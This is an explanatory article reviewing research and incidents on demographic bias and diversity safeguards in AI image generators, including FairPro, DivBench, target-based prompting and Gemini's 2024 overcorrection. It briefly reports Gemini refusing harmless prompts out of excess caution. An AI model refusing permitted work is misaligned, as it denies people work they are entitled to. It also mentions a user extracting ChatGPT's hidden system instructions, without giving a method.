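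A system prompt that requests detail can lead a language model to add personal attributes, even if the prompt doesn't mention them. Qwen-Image's system prompt calls for a description of colours, shapes, sizes, textures and the positions of objects, and doesn't mention people's sex or ethnicity. When Park and colleagues had a language model expand "a home health aide" for the fourth level of COMPBIAS, it described "a professional woman in her late 40s". It described an agricultural scientist as a middle-aged man with a beard and glasses.

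The effect on a dataset therefore depends on whether the service rewrites the prompt anew for each image. If the publisher saved one revised version of "a doctor at work" that mentions a grey-haired man and used it 900 times, it would get 900 images of grey-haired men. With 900 separate rewrites, the share of men would depend on how many of the rewrites specified a man.

### When fixing one attribute skews another

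Specifying the doctor's sex may not help the publisher avoid these assumptions. In Park and colleagues' tests, average bias was higher when the prompt specified one attribute, even though the score excluded that attribute. For example, the prompt "A female civil engineer" often produced images of white women with blonde hair.

Specifying one attribute in a prompt can skew another, because a model learns combinations of attributes. Suppose the prompt "an engineer" produces images of 50 men, of whom 40 are Asian and 10 white, and 50 women, of whom 10 are Asian and 40 white. Ethnicity is evenly split overall. If the model keeps the same pattern when someone asks for a female engineer, 80% of the results will be white, because the men who balanced the total are no longer included.

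Specifying one attribute can make some others more skewed and others less. With InternVL3 as the judge, SANA1.5's score for ethnicity rose from 0.773 for occupations alone to 0.881 with an attribute added, while its score for age fell from 0.793 to 0.756. Qwen-Image showed the same pattern. Asking for 500 women and 500 men would balance the sexes, but the publisher would still need to check ethnicity and age within each half.

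### FairPro: a new system prompt for each request

Park and colleagues propose FairPro, which replaces the fixed system prompt with one written for each request. The language model first considers which stereotypes might appear in an image made from the user's prompt. It then writes instructions that keep what the user specified and encourage variety in the rest. The system encodes the prompt under these instructions and generates the image as usual. FairPro needs no retraining, and it increased total generation time by about 5% for Qwen-Image and 23% for SANA1.5.

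| Bias score | Qwen-Image, default | Qwen-Image, FairPro | SANA1.5, default | SANA1.5, FairPro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gender | 0.925 | 0.816 | 0.906 | 0.771 |
| Age | 0.978 | 0.958 | 0.946 | 0.933 |
| Ethnicity | 0.826 | 0.741 | 0.828 | 0.709 |
| Appearance | 0.878 | 0.859 | 0.823 | 0.745 |
| Average | 0.902 | 0.844 | 0.876 | 0.790 |

FairPro reduced bias more than removing the system prompt did, but the bias scores are still high. With two groups, the improvement in Qwen-Image's gender score would correspond to a change from about 96:4 to 91:9. The age score barely changed. Equal shares of each age group are also a doubtful standard, because the original categories appear to include children, and a fair set of accountant images shouldn't include any. With ages regrouped as young, middle-aged and older adults, FairPro lowered Qwen-Image's score by only 0.001.

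The method depends on tailoring the instructions to each prompt. A fixed fairness instruction slightly increased bias in both models when the prompts named only an occupation, from 0.859 to 0.880 in Qwen-Image and from 0.857 to 0.872 in SANA1.5. Rewriting the user's prompt while keeping the default system prompt had little effect. In one case, "a doctor" became "a healthcare professional in diverse settings", which varies the location but doesn't specify the doctor's sex or ethnicity.

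FairPro hardly affected performance on GenEval, a general test of whether images contain what the prompt asks for. But on the prompts that named only an occupation, SANA1.5's images matched the text slightly less well, and their similarity score fell from 0.275 to 0.262. FairPro's improvements were smaller on TIBET, a set of prompts from other researchers, where Qwen-Image's average fell from 0.847 to 0.821 (lower is better).

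To use FairPro, the publisher would need a model whose system prompt it can change, which in practice means running an open model itself. FairPro also has no setting for a target proportion, only general instructions to promote fairness, diversity and inclusivity. If the publisher wanted 60% women to match British medical students, it would have to count the results and adjust them itself.

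## How diversity safeguards work, and when they overshoot

A diversity safeguard is a step that tries to vary the people or places in generated images without retraining the model. Image services have used such safeguards since at least 2022, and FairPro is a research version of one. The same safeguard can improve a set of pictures of "a nurse", where the prompt leaves the person's sex and ethnicity open, and spoil a set of "a Viking chieftain", where the historical setting largely determines them. Over-diversity is variation that the prompt or its setting rules out.

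### Three designs and two prompts

The simplest design adds the same instruction to every prompt, such as "show people of diverse genders and ethnicities". If a user requests 100 pictures of "a nurse", the model receives the same text 100 times, with nothing to specify who should appear in each picture. The nurses may vary, stay as they were without the instruction, or change from one uniform type to another. For "a Viking chieftain", the same instruction conflicts with the history, and the pictures may follow either. Some versions add a demographic term instead. Adding "female" to every prompt would make all the nurses women, as many models already do, and all the Viking chieftains women as well.

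A second design draws attributes at random. The program assigns a share to each value of an attribute, such as 50% men and 50% women, and 25% for each of four ancestries. Before each picture, it draws one value per attribute and adds these values to the prompt. If the pictures match the prompts, about 50 of the 100 nurses will be men, give or take 10. But with the same shares, only one Viking in eight (½ × ¼) will be a man of European ancestry.

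ChatGPT once had a rule of this kind. *ChatGPT image bias* (Popular AI, 2026) recounts how Derek Leben extracted the chatbot's hidden instructions in December 2023. The instructions required ChatGPT to state a gender and an ancestry for people in its image descriptions, and to give the ancestries "EQUAL probability". A month later, the rule was gone. A language model that follows such a rule only imitates a random draw, so the actual shares of each ancestry could have been quite unequal.

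The third design checks the context first. A language model reads the prompt and lists the values each attribute may take. The program then picks from those values to approximate a target distribution and rewrites the prompt accordingly. For "a nurse", the list should include both sexes and every ancestry, so the pictures vary as they do under the random draw. For "a Viking chieftain", it should include only European ancestry and probably only men, so all 100 prompts stay close to what the user wrote. The language model's knowledge limits how well the design works. The design is least reliable where a group was rare but present, because the check must either count that group as possible or leave it out.

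### DALL·E 2 and Gemini

In July 2022, OpenAI changed how DALL·E 2 handled prompts that describe a person without giving a race or gender, such as "firefighter". According to OpenAI's *Reducing bias and improving safety in DALL·E 2*, the aim was to reflect the diversity of the world's population. In an internal test, users were 12 times more likely to say that the images included people of diverse backgrounds after the change. OpenAI gives no starting figure, so the share could have risen from 1% to 12% or from 8% to 96%.

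OpenAI didn't explain how the technique worked, but users noticed that some images contained words they hadn't asked for. Jamie Simon of the University of California, Berkeley, quoted in a report in the AI Incident Database, found this surprising because generated images rarely contain coherent text that isn't in the prompt. The words probably appeared because the system was adding demographic terms to users' prompts.

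Some users complained about the results. Popular AI describes a forum post from that month by someone making storyboards, whose characters changed ethnicity from one picture to the next. In January 2024, a developer using DALL·E 3 asked for a child called Kate making pizza with friends. The rewritten prompt made the children Caucasian, Hispanic, South Asian, Black and Middle Eastern. These individual complaints don't show how often such things happened. The pizza prompt also shows a separate weakness, because the rewriter put all the variety into a single picture. A hundred pictures with that same mix would have balanced totals but still look formulaic.

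Google's trouble with Gemini was far more public. Google added image generation to the chatbot in early February 2024. Within three weeks, users were sharing pictures of Black Vikings and Black Nazi soldiers and complaining that Gemini seemed to refuse to show white people, according to Gizmodo's *Google Says It Got It Wrong Over Its AI Imagery* (2024). Google paused the generation of all images of people on 22 February, according to Fox Business' *Google admits its Gemini AI 'got it wrong'*, and explained itself the next day.

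In *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better*, Google senior vice president Prabhakar Raghavan (2024) attributed the problem to two faults. Google had tuned the feature to show a range of people but hadn't allowed for prompts where a range was clearly wrong. The model had also become much more cautious than intended and refused harmless prompts. Raghavan's examples show how the third design should behave. Someone who asks for football players may want a range of people, but someone who asks for "a white veterinarian with a dog", or for people in a particular historical setting, should get exactly that.

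Raghavan did not explain what "tuning" involved. It could mean hidden instructions, further training or both, so we know a check on context was missing but not at which step Google should have added it. Refusals can also leave gaps in a dataset. If the medical publisher ordered equal numbers of doctors from several ethnic groups and the service refused the prompt for one group, the dataset would have no doctors from that group, even though none of its pictures was wrong.

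In July 2025, a US executive order on the language models that federal agencies buy cited the case as an example of ideology distorting a model's output. The order mentioned popes, Vikings and the Founding Fathers but did not name Google.

### What the providers now publish

OpenAI has published less about representation in its latest safety documents than it did in 2025. Its *Addendum to GPT-4o System Card* (2025) accompanied the image generator that succeeded DALL·E 3. According to a summary by Popular AI, OpenAI wanted the generator to show a broader range of people than the most common groups, accepted that the result might not match a particular culture or place, and said that users' explicit preferences should be followed. The card's measurements, as summarised by the AI vendor OwnYourAI, showed that the new model produced more varied people than DALL·E 3 on every attribute measured,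 though some skew remained.

Neither OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.0 System Card* (2026) nor its *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card*, published later that year, contains such measurements. Both concentrate on how well the system blocks forbidden images, such as sexual or violent ones. OpenAI may still test who appears by default, but a publisher can't learn the answer from these cards.

Specialist teams at Google, separate from the developers, evaluated representation, according to Google DeepMind's *Imagen 4 Model Card* from May 2025. Google has since been replacing Imagen with its Gemini image models. The newest image model listed in Google DeepMind's *Model cards* is Nano Banana 2.1, whose card the company updated in October 2026.

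### One instruction, five models

Users can also write their own safeguard by adding an instruction to the prompt. In *Prompting Away Stereotypes?*, Raza, Powers and colleagues (2025) tested this in a pilot with five models and five jobs (chief executive, nurse, software engineer, teacher and athlete). They generated about 500 pictures. For each job, each model produced ten from a neutral prompt, such as "A nurse at work", and ten more with the instruction added. The instruction was mainly to "Ensure diversity across gender and ethnicity across the batch; avoid stereotypes", but it also specified a single person in a realistic style.

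At least two people labelled each picture. The table averages the published results over the five jobs. The last two columns give the average distance from an even split of men and women, in percentage points.

| Model | Women, neutral prompt | Women, with instruction | Distance, neutral prompt | Distance, with instruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DALL·E 3 | 64% | 72% | 22 | 30 |
| Imagen 4 | 58% | 84% | 32 | 38 |
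| FLUX.1-dev | 57% | 60% | 31 | 30 |
| SDXL Turbo | 40% | 78% | 50 | 36 |
| Grok-2 Image | 40% | 82% | 50 | 48 |

The instruction raised women's average share in all five models, but only SDXL Turbo came clearly closer to balance within each job. Grok-2's chief executives and software engineers changed from all men to all women, and its nurses and teachers were all women both times. (With only ten pictures per job, even a perfectly balanced model would average about 12 points from an even split.)

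Raza and colleagues conclude that Imagen 4 and SDXL Turbo diversified strongly, DALL·E 3 responded little and Grok-2 often overcorrected. They rate SDXL Turbo too generously. With the instruction, its nurses changed from all white to all Black, and its teachers from all white to all Asian. These people look diverse when pooled across jobs, but a publisher that needed pictures of nurses would still get people of only one race.

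The wording of the instruction may explain some of these reversals. It calls for diversity "across the batch", but the example code in the paper requests one picture at a time, so the model generates each picture without access to the other nine. The instruction also rules out stereotypes. If the stereotypical chief executive is a man, a model can meet that requirement by drawing a woman, and if it does this for each of the ten requests, all ten pictures will show women.

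Raza and colleagues ran no significance tests. A change from no women to ten out of ten is far too large to be chance, but many of the smaller changes could be. The percentages also leave out people the labellers did not see as Asian, Black or white. For DALL·E 3's nurses with the instruction, the published share of women is 29%. This can only be two out of seven, since there were at most ten pictures. The three missing pictures may show the people the instruction added, such as Latino or Middle Eastern nurses.

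### Measuring too little and too much diversity

All the prompts in that pilot leave the person's identity open, so it can't detect misplaced variety, as in the Viking case. *Beyond Overcorrection* (Friedrich, Welsch and colleagues, 2025) introduces DivBench, a 60-prompt test that measures both missing and misplaced variety. Twenty prompts, such as "farmer" and "CEO", leave sex and race open. Another 20, such as "pope" and "actress", fix the sex, and the last 20, such as "samurai" and "Maasai person", fix the race. The team checked the fixed attributes against sources such as Wikipedia and Wikidata.

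DivBench borrows two measures from the evaluation of search engines and classifiers:

precision = correct groups shown ÷ all groups shown

recall = correct groups shown ÷ all groups that are possible

Low precision indicates over-diversity, and low recall indicates too little diversity. If every picture of a farmer shows a man, precision is 1, because men are correct, but recall is 0.5, because women are missing. If the pictures of a pope include women, recall is 1 and precision is 0.5. A combined score, F1, weighs the two errors equally:

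F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

The farmers and the popes both score 0.67. Some users would reject the choice of equal weighting, because a female pope in a history book is a factual error, while an all-male set of farmers is only incomplete.

Friedrich and colleagues generated 100 pictures per prompt with each image generator and used a vision-language model to label them. Nearly all the generators had high precision, but most, including DALL·E 3, Imagen 3, FLUX and the versions of Stable Diffusion, had low recall. Too little diversity was therefore still a more common fault than too much. Adobe's Firefly was the exception, with the highest recall and the best combined score, but it was also the most prone to over-diversity.

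The team then tried three safeguards on Stable Diffusion 3.5. The first drew at random between "male" and "female", and between racial groups. It used the drawn terms to steer the image during generation, without changing the prompt. The second steered the image in the same way, but only after a language model had decided which attributes were open. The third used the language model's decisions to rewrite the prompt. The language model made those decisions by completing a sentence about the sex and descent of, say, a pope several times, and the program took a majority vote.

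Rewriting the prompt gave the best precision, recall and combined score, and context-aware steering had the second-best combined score. The random draw had lower precision because it also changed people whose attributes the prompt had fixed. On this test, a safeguard that checks the context can add variety without losing accuracy. The second and third methods both relied on the language model's judgement but scored differently, so that judgement isn't the only thing that matters. Rewriting also states implied attributes explicitly, and Friedrich and colleagues observe that image models handle an attribute better when the prompt states it, as in "firewoman", than when the prompt only implies it, as in "pope".

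DivBench has two weaknesses as a guide for a dataset. Its definitions cover which groups appear but not how often, so 99 men and one woman could count as full recall for "farmer". Some of the answers it treats as correct are also doubtful. For example, it assigns a race to "Olympic medal winner", though athletes of many backgrounds have won medals, so a safeguard could lose points for correctly varying the medallists' race.

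### Setting a target

After identifying which attributes are open, a safeguard still needs target shares for them. In *Who Defines Fairness?*, Nizam and Davis (2026) let the user choose these shares through a method called target-based prompting. The user can ask for equal shares, shares based on national or global statistics, or a custom distribution. If the user chooses statistics, GPT-4o supplies the groups, their shares, its sources and a confidence score. In the example for American doctors, the shares are 55.2% white, 19.7% Asian, 5.8% Black and 19.3% "other".

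The program then divides the pictures between the groups:

pictures for a group ≈ the group's target share × total pictures

For 100 pictures, that means 55 prompts for a white doctor, 20 for an Asian doctor, 6 for a Black doctor and 19 for "other", a category that an image model can't draw. Because the quotas are fixed, the mix of prompts doesn't depend on chance. If GPT-4o finds no reliable statistics, as for "a smiling person", the program gives equal shares to six skin types, from lightest to darkest.

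Nizam and Davis tested 30 jobs and six other prompts. They mostly used Realistic Vision, a model based on Stable Diffusion, and made 50 pictures per prompt for each setting. In high-status jobs, such as doctor and judge, a target of equal shares cut the second-lightest skin type from 69% of pictures to 27%, and raised the two darkest types from under 2% to 30%. They measured the remaining gap by sorting people into light, medium and dark skin and adding up the squared differences from the target:

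error = (p₁ − q₁)² + (p₂ − q₂)² + (p₃ − q₃)²

Each p is a group's share of the people in the pictures, and each q is the target for that share. If 80% of the people have light skin, 15% medium and 5% dark, the error is 0.33 against a target of one third for each group. Across four image models, the method reduced the average error by between 69% and 91%.

Nizam and Davis's quotas fix how many prompts name each group, but they don't guarantee that the groups appear equally often in the images. Nizam and Davis also ran two older methods, EntiGen and ITI-GEN, which produced mostly dark-skinned people. In EntiGen's pictures of low-status jobs, the share was 93%. They think this happens because captions on the web mention dark skin more often than light skin, so a model responds strongly to a request for dark skin and weakly to a request for light skin. This would affect any safeguard that adds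 such terms, including their own.

The published comparison between methods is also less certain than it looks, because the paper's table may mix two scales. If at least 69% of the people in the ordinary high-status pictures have light skin and fewer than 2% have dark skin, the formula gives an error of at least 0.22, but the table lists 0.179. The figures for EntiGen do fit the formula. This inconsistency weakens the claim of a 65% lead over the next best method, Fair Diffusion, which did better on middle-status jobs.

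*KG-FairDiff* (2026) sets a fixed target and rewrites the user's prompt to try to reach it. It uses a knowledge graph of about 1,200 linked facts about stereotypes, their opposites and cultural customs. The program finds the five facts closest to the user's prompt, and GPT-4o uses them to rewrite the prompt. GPT-4o then scores the new version for bias, inclusiveness and cultural fit. The program accepts a version that scores at least 0.75 out of 1 and stays close enough in meaning to the original. Otherwise it tries again, up to five times. In the published algorithm, the fifth version goes to the image model even if it fails.

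The loop never checks an image. GPT-4o scores its own text, and the paper acknowledges that nobody has tested whether those scores predict fairer images. In the paper's example, the rewriter adds "male" and "middle-aged" to a prompt that included neither, so the publisher would need a new rewrite for each picture. The rule to preserve the user's stated attributes gives no protection for "a Viking chieftain", because the prompt includes none, so the result would depend on GPT-4o's judgment of what fits the culture.

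The researchers aimed for equal shares of the categories used by FairFace, a program that labels faces. As with FairPro, equal shares are a doubtful target for age, because three of the nine age groups cover people under 20. The table shows the effective number of groups before and after rewriting. As in GeoDiv, this number is 1 if everyone belongs to one group, and its maximum here is 7 for ethnicity and 9 for age.

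| Model | Ethnicity, before | Ethnicity, after | Age, before | Age, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-Image-1 | 3.97 | 3.52 | 3.25 | 4.41 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 3.55 | 3.28 | 3.97 | 3.94 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 3.73 | 3.19 | 2.24 | 3.05 |
| Qwen (2512 version) | 1.56 | 2.82 | 3.44 | 2.78 |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large | 2.21 | 2.63 | 1.60 | 2.29 |
| Z-Image | 2.82 | 2.88 | 2.83 | 4.04 |
| SD Lightning | 3.38 | 3.92 | 3.64 | 4.77 |

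With the rewritten prompts, ethnic variety rose in all four open models and fell in all three commercial ones, which had started with the most variety. These counts leave out an eighth model listed in the paper, GPT-5-image, because its figures are identical to GPT-Image-1's in every row, probably due to a copying error. The paper suggests that built-in filters in some models conflict with the rewritten prompts. If so, a publisher that adds its own safeguard to a commercial service may get less variety than it would without one.

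Prompt rewriting appeared to worsen gender balance in Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large, partly because the overall figure combines all prompts. The overall split between the sexes went from about 54:46 to 68:32, but the typical prompt moved closer to balance, from 27 points away from an even split to 21. Before rewriting, the mostly male jobs and the mostly female jobs had cancelled each other out in the total. Combining prompts also makes SDXL Turbo's all-Black nurses and all-Asian teachers look diverse, so a dataset needs a count for each prompt as well as an overall one.

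*KG-FairDiff* reports much larger improvements than an earlier method, MinorityPrompt, on an older version of Stable Diffusion. The study did not test GPT-4o rewriting prompts without the knowledge graph, so the graph's contribution is unclear. In the comparison with MinorityPrompt, the face detector found 395 fewer faces after rewriting. The researchers suspect that the detector misses non-Western faces more often, in which case the counts would understate the variety.

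### Who should choose the target?

Each of these safeguards has a target, but the person who types the prompt seldom sets it.

| Safeguard | Target when the person is left open | Who sets it |
|---|---|---|
| DALL·E 2 in 2022 | The diversity of the world's population | OpenAI |
| ChatGPT's instructions in December 2023 | An equal chance for each listed ancestry | OpenAI |
| Context-aware rewriting in DivBench | The groups that a language model considers possible | The language model |
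| KG-FairDiff | Equal shares of a classifier's categories | The researchers |
| Target-based prompting | Equal shares, statistics or any other distribution | The user, often with figures from GPT-4o |

One argument for letting users choose the reference distribution is that no single one suits every purpose. The publisher knows that its readers are British medical students, but OpenAI doesn't. A provider that applies one target to everybody also imposes a contested standard on people who never see it. Nizam and Davis also argue that leaving the choice to the user can open it to scrutiny. Their program records the target, the sources and the confidence score, so an outsider can compare the pictures with what the user intended and dispute the intention itself.

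However, a tool that follows any target will also follow a bad one. As a stress test, Nizam and Davis set a target for high-status jobs of 80% Black people, 10% Indian, 5% white and 5% Asian. Of the 50 pictures, 43 showed people with the darkest skin type. The program could presumably be set to 100% white people in the same way, and its formula for extreme targets explicitly allows one group to have the entire share. Nizam and Davis acknowledge that people could use it to exclude others.

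Users may also choose badly without meaning to. Participants in the study by Richter, Krügel and Uhl mostly wanted pictures to match what they believed the real proportions to be, but such beliefs can be wrong. So can GPT-4o's figures, and a confidence score of 0.82 may make a mistaken statistic look authoritative. The list of groups also affects the result. "Equal shares" gives Black people a quarter of the pictures if GPT-4o returns four groups and a sixth if it returns six.

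A more basic difficulty is that someone who wants one picture of a nurse for a slide can't set proportions, because these exist only across thousands of such requests, and only the provider sees all the requests. The model's default would decide who appears if every user left the choice to it, and the pictures overall would be as skewed as before if everyone asked for the typical nurse. The provider therefore has to choose a target for single pictures, but it can publish that target, apply it only when the prompt doesn't specify who should appear, and let users override it.

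A dataset is different, because one maker orders all the pictures and can take responsibility for the proportions, so the medical publisher should set the target itself. Women make up 60% of new British medical students. To match that share, the publisher could replace its 900 requests for "a doctor at work" with 540 for a female doctor and 360 for a male doctor. Quotas for sex alone would not control ethnicity, age or what the doctors are doing. If the service returns the revised prompts, the publisher can also check whether a hidden safeguard has changed any of its requests.

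## What demographic variety leaves unchanged

Even if the medical publisher's quotas for women and men work perfectly, the model's defaults still decide everything else in the pictures.

### What a safeguard sets

A basic rule of probability separates what the safeguard controls from what it doesn't:

image set = Σ P(a) × P(rest of image | a)

Here a is the attribute that the safeguard varies, such as sex, and P(a) is the share of images with each value of a. P(rest of image | a) describes everything else in the images with that value, and Σ is the sum over all values. A safeguard that fills a quota or picks an attribute at random sets P(a) but does not change P(rest of image | a). For example, it does not change how the model depicts a woman when the prompt asks for one.

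Suppose 80% of a model's female doctors pose for the camera, compared with 20% of its male doctors. In a set with 30% women, the share of posing doctors is

0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.2 = 38%

Raising women's share to 60% raises the share of posing doctors to 56%. In a set of 1,000, the number of women shown at work would double from 60 to 120, a real improvement. But four out of five female doctors would still be posing, and fewer doctors overall would be shown at work than before.

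### Balanced totals and missing combinations

A set can also have equal shares by sex and equal shares by ethnicity while leaving out a whole group of people. In this invented set of 1,000 doctors, both counts are perfectly balanced:

| | Men | Women | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asian | 50 | 200 | 250 |
| Black | 250 | 0 | 250 |
| Middle Eastern | 150 | 100 | 250 |
| White | 50 | 200 | 250 |
| Total | 500 | 500 | 1,000 |

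With these totals, the number of Black women could be anything from 0 to 250. It would be 125 if sex and ethnicity were unrelated.

In the Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium portraits described earlier, young Black women were much rarer than the separate shares for age, race and gender predicted. Wei and colleagues compare this kind of gap to a 1976 lawsuit by Black women against General Motors. The law then recognised race discrimination, measured against Black men, and sex discrimination, measured against white women, but not the combination of the two that the women described.

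In *Mitigate One, Skew Another?*, Shukla, Chinchure and colleagues (2025) use the formula above to predict how balancing one attribute affects another. They generate 48 images for each version of a prompt, such as an athlete of each ethnicity, pool the versions in equal numbers, and compare the pool with images from the original prompt. In one model, the South Asian athletes were mostly men, so balancing ethnicity worsened the balance between the sexes. The side effect can also be helpful. Stable Diffusion 3.5 drew librarians in informal clothes with happier expressions, so varying the clothes also varied the expressions.

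These predictions had a correlation of 0.65 with the results when the team applied a safeguard. That is good support for using the formula as a practical guide, although it leaves much of the variation unexplained. In a separate test on 26 occupations with Stable Diffusion 1.4, reducing one bias made others worse in more than 29% of cases, though some of those changes could be due to chance.

The publisher can avoid missing combinations by setting a quota for each one, such as 125 Black women. But this only makes the formula more detailed, and it still applies to whatever the quotas don't mention.

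### Men at work and women posing

Chakraborty, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026), in *Strike a POSE Auditing and Undoing Gender Depiction Bias in Text-to-Image Generation*, tested what bias remains when the prompt specifies the person's sex. They generated pairs of images from prompts that differed only in the word "man" or "woman", such as prompts for a realistic photograph of a man and of a woman working as a chef. Both images in a pair started from the same random noise, so only the changed word could cause differences between them. They used 20 occupations and four open models: Stable Diffusion 2.0 and 3.5, FLUX.1-dev and PixArt-Σ.

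The team drew the features it compared from descriptions of the images instead of choosing them in advance. A vision-language model described details such as each person's activity, gaze, expression and clothes, with instructions not to mention or infer gender. A program grouped the phrases into a list of features, which the team fixed before comparing men with women. The vision-language model then answered a yes-or-no question about each feature in each image. The team also used separate programs to find objects and locate the person's wrists, to check who was holding what.

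In images from all four models, women were less likely than men to be doing the job or looking down at their work, and more likely to be idle or posing. Men more often held the tools of the job, such as a firefighter's hose or a judge's gavel. PixArt-Σ showed the man doing the work more often than the woman in 18 of the 20 occupations.

To find out how much of this came from the occupation, the team made the same comparison with prompts that named no job:

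role-specific gap = gap with the job named − gap with no job named

The gaps in activity and head position appeared only when the prompt named a job, not in the plain portraits. They tended to be larger for jobs that few American women do, and this trend was statistically significant in three of the four models. A publisher that adds women to a male-dominated specialty to challenge a stereotype could therefore get an especially stereotyped picture of each woman.

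Although the prompts never mentioned age, women also looked younger than men in 79 of the 80 combinations of model and occupation. The average difference ranged from 1.8 to 9.1 years, depending on the model. In three models, the difference was larger in better-paid jobs, which include medicine.

The jobs with the largest gaps in posture and activity differed across the four models. The correlation between any two models' rankings was between 0.04 and 0.45, so the publisher couldn't use these results to predict which specialties would have the largest gaps in its own model.

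### Objects that change with their owner

Naming a demographic group in a prompt can change the image even when nobody appears in it. In *When Cars Have Stereotypes* (2025, since revised to include newer models), Choi, Lee and colleagues asked five models for images of eight everyday objects. Each prompt either named an intended owner, as in "car for women, one product only, no people", or left the owner out. The nine owner groups were defined by age, sex or ethnicity. Each model made 20 images per prompt, for a total of 8,000. GPT-4o then labelled eight attributes of each image, such as colour and body type.

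GPT Image-1 drew 20 sedans when the prompt for a car named no owner, and 20 hatchbacks when the car was "for young adults". When the owners were women, Flux.2 Pro drew rose gold laptops every time. GPT Image-1 drew chocolate brown teddy bears for Black people. For "cup for women", Flux.2 Pro and Imagen 4 drew menstrual cups.

In 852 cases, all 20 images shared the same value of an attribute. The paper gives this as 26.6% of all combinations of model, object and group, but that percentage is correct only if each of the eight attributes counts as a separate case and the prompts with no owner are included. Some of the 852 cases are therefore ordinary uniformity, like the 20 sedans, and don't show that the stated group changed the images. Changes from one prompt to another are better evidence of the group's effect.

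Even these changes aren't always a fault. Someone who types "laptop for women" has asked for a product aimed at women, and Choi and colleagues accept that real preferences may differ between groups. They object to exaggeration, and no real group of women chooses rose gold every time. Given this result, the publisher has reason to check the surroundings as well as the people, because a model asked for the office of a female doctor may style the furniture to suit a stereotype.

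### Attractiveness across 14 groups

The image collection made by Alvero and colleagues is a good test of the argument because its main part has exactly equal quotas. They requested five images for every combination of 14 racial, ethnic and national groups, two sexes and eight occupations from each of 27 systems, which gives

14 × 2 × 8 × 5 = 1,120 images per system

None of the prompts mentioned attractiveness. With additional prompts that left out the group, sex or job, the collection came to 51,300 faces.

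Three programs scored the generated faces and 89,435 photographs of real people. Two were trained on human ratings of attractiveness from the SCUT and MEBeauty collections. The third, which the team used as a secondary check, was trained on labels on celebrity photographs. The team also asked 550 American adults to rate a sample of 1,374 generated and real faces from 1 to 7.

Human raters thought the generated faces looked better than the real ones, rating all 23 generators that had enough images above the photographs by between 0.34 and 2.06 points. The scoring programs gave some newer commercial models little or no advantage over photographs, but the human raters still rated those models higher. Between Midjourney versions 6 and 8, the advantage grew in the human ratings but shrank in the programs' scores.

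SCUT ranked white faces as the most attractive and MEBeauty ranked Korean faces first, but all three programs put Ethiopian, Black and Nigerian faces in the bottom three places, with Nigerian faces last. With SCUT and MEBeauty, white faces scored higher than Black and Nigerian faces in all 27 systems.

The scoring programs may themselves be biased against Black people, so Alvero and colleagues ran the same programs on photographs. The table shows how many standard deviations higher white faces scored than Black faces.

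| Scoring program | Photographs | Generated faces |
|---|---|---|
| SCUT | 0.23 | 0.61 |
| MEBeauty | 0.38 | 0.74 |
| Celebrity labels | 0.03 | 0.17 |

A constant bias can't explain why the gaps in the two columns differ, because a program that always subtracted the same amount from a Black person's score would produce equal gaps. A program that particularly favoured polished images of white people could still explain the difference. Differences in skin lightness, apparent age, blur and 38 other facial features explained little of the gap in MEBeauty's scores and about a quarter of the gap in SCUT's.

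The ethnic ranking is weaker evidence about human opinion than the general result, because it comes mainly from these programs' scores. Those scores correlated with the human ratings at only 0.48 to 0.61, and the programs disagreed most about Black faces. Still, the gap appears in so many systems that equal quotas clearly don't guarantee equally flattering pictures.

Alvero and colleagues then tested whether attractive generated faces affect how people judge real ones. They asked 570 American adults to evaluate applicants for a customer service job. Everyone first rated the same four candidates. Each participant then saw eight profiles whose faces were all real, all retouched versions of those real faces, or all AI-generated. These profiles were mixed with 12 test candidates, who had real photographs and were the same for everyone. The written qualifications for each profile also stayed the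 same.

Participants who saw the generated faces advanced 72.5% of the test candidates to an interview, compared with 77.4% among those who saw only real faces. They also rated the test candidates about 0.15 points lower on hireability and 0.17 points lower on trustworthiness. Retouched faces had almost no effect: participants who saw them advanced 78.2% of the test candidates. The candidates with generated faces scored slightly higher than those with real faces on hireability and trustworthiness, but were not clearly more likely to advance to an interview.

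This is moderate evidence of a harmful contrast. The team registered its main analyses in advance, and all three results were statistically significant after correction for multiple outcomes, two of them narrowly. But the team chose generated faces with very high ratings, averaging 5.75 compared with 2.99 for the real ones, so ordinary generated pictures would probably have a smaller effect. The retouching was also very light. The experiment therefore can't show whether people reacted to the faces because they were artificial or just because they were much more attractive. It also didn't test whether the gap between ethnic groups affects real applicants.

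### A balanced magazine cover and two festivals

A model that shows a good mix of people can still produce narrow cultural content. *T2I-BiasBench* (Jaiswal, Arjaria and colleagues, 2026) compared Gemini 2.5 Flash with three older open models. When prompted for a magazine cover with the most beautiful person in the world, Gemini showed four ethnic groups in roughly equal numbers, while 74% of the people in Stable Diffusion 1.5's images were white.

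For the prompt "People celebrating a festival in India", every image from Gemini showed Holi or Diwali, two of the country's best-known festivals. Each picture was correct, but none showed any of India's hundreds of regional festivals. Stable Diffusion 1.5 showed Holi and Diwali almost exclusively. Koala Lightning, a small open model, had the widest range of the four models.

The evidence for Gemini is thin because the team generated only 15 images per prompt. If 18% of Gemini's festival pictures showed other festivals, a sample of 15 would miss them all about one time in 20. The labels came from words in automatic captions, which can leave out or misname a festival. Gemini's balance was also limited to the magazine cover, and all 15 of its surgeons were women.

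It's also unclear what the right mix of festivals would be. Diwali and Holi are celebrated far more widely than most regional festivals, so giving every festival an equal share would misrepresent India too. But a textbook chapter on Indian public holidays would need more than these two, and instructions to vary the sex and ethnicity of the people shown would not add others.

### Photos, storyboards and comics

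All the evidence so far comes from single pictures. A picture story also has to show who causes a problem and who solves it. In *Investigating Social Bias in Narrative Image Generation* (2026), Park, Min and colleagues tested whether showing these roles brings out more stereotypes. Their prompts described two people, such as a truck driver and an optometrist, and an event in which one of them failed to help, without specifying which one. They used 70 prompts in English and 70 in Korean, covering subjects such as age, disability, religion and social class, and requested each scene as a photo, a storyboard and a four-panel comic.

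One of the researchers labelled each result as matching the stereotype, reversing it or neither. Four commercial models, including GPT-Image-2 and Nano Banana Pro, matched the stereotype in 25.9% of photos. The share was 9.6 percentage points higher in storyboards and 18.2 points higher in comics. (Two open models, SDXL and FLUX.1-dev, mostly failed to follow the prompts closely enough to show a bias.)

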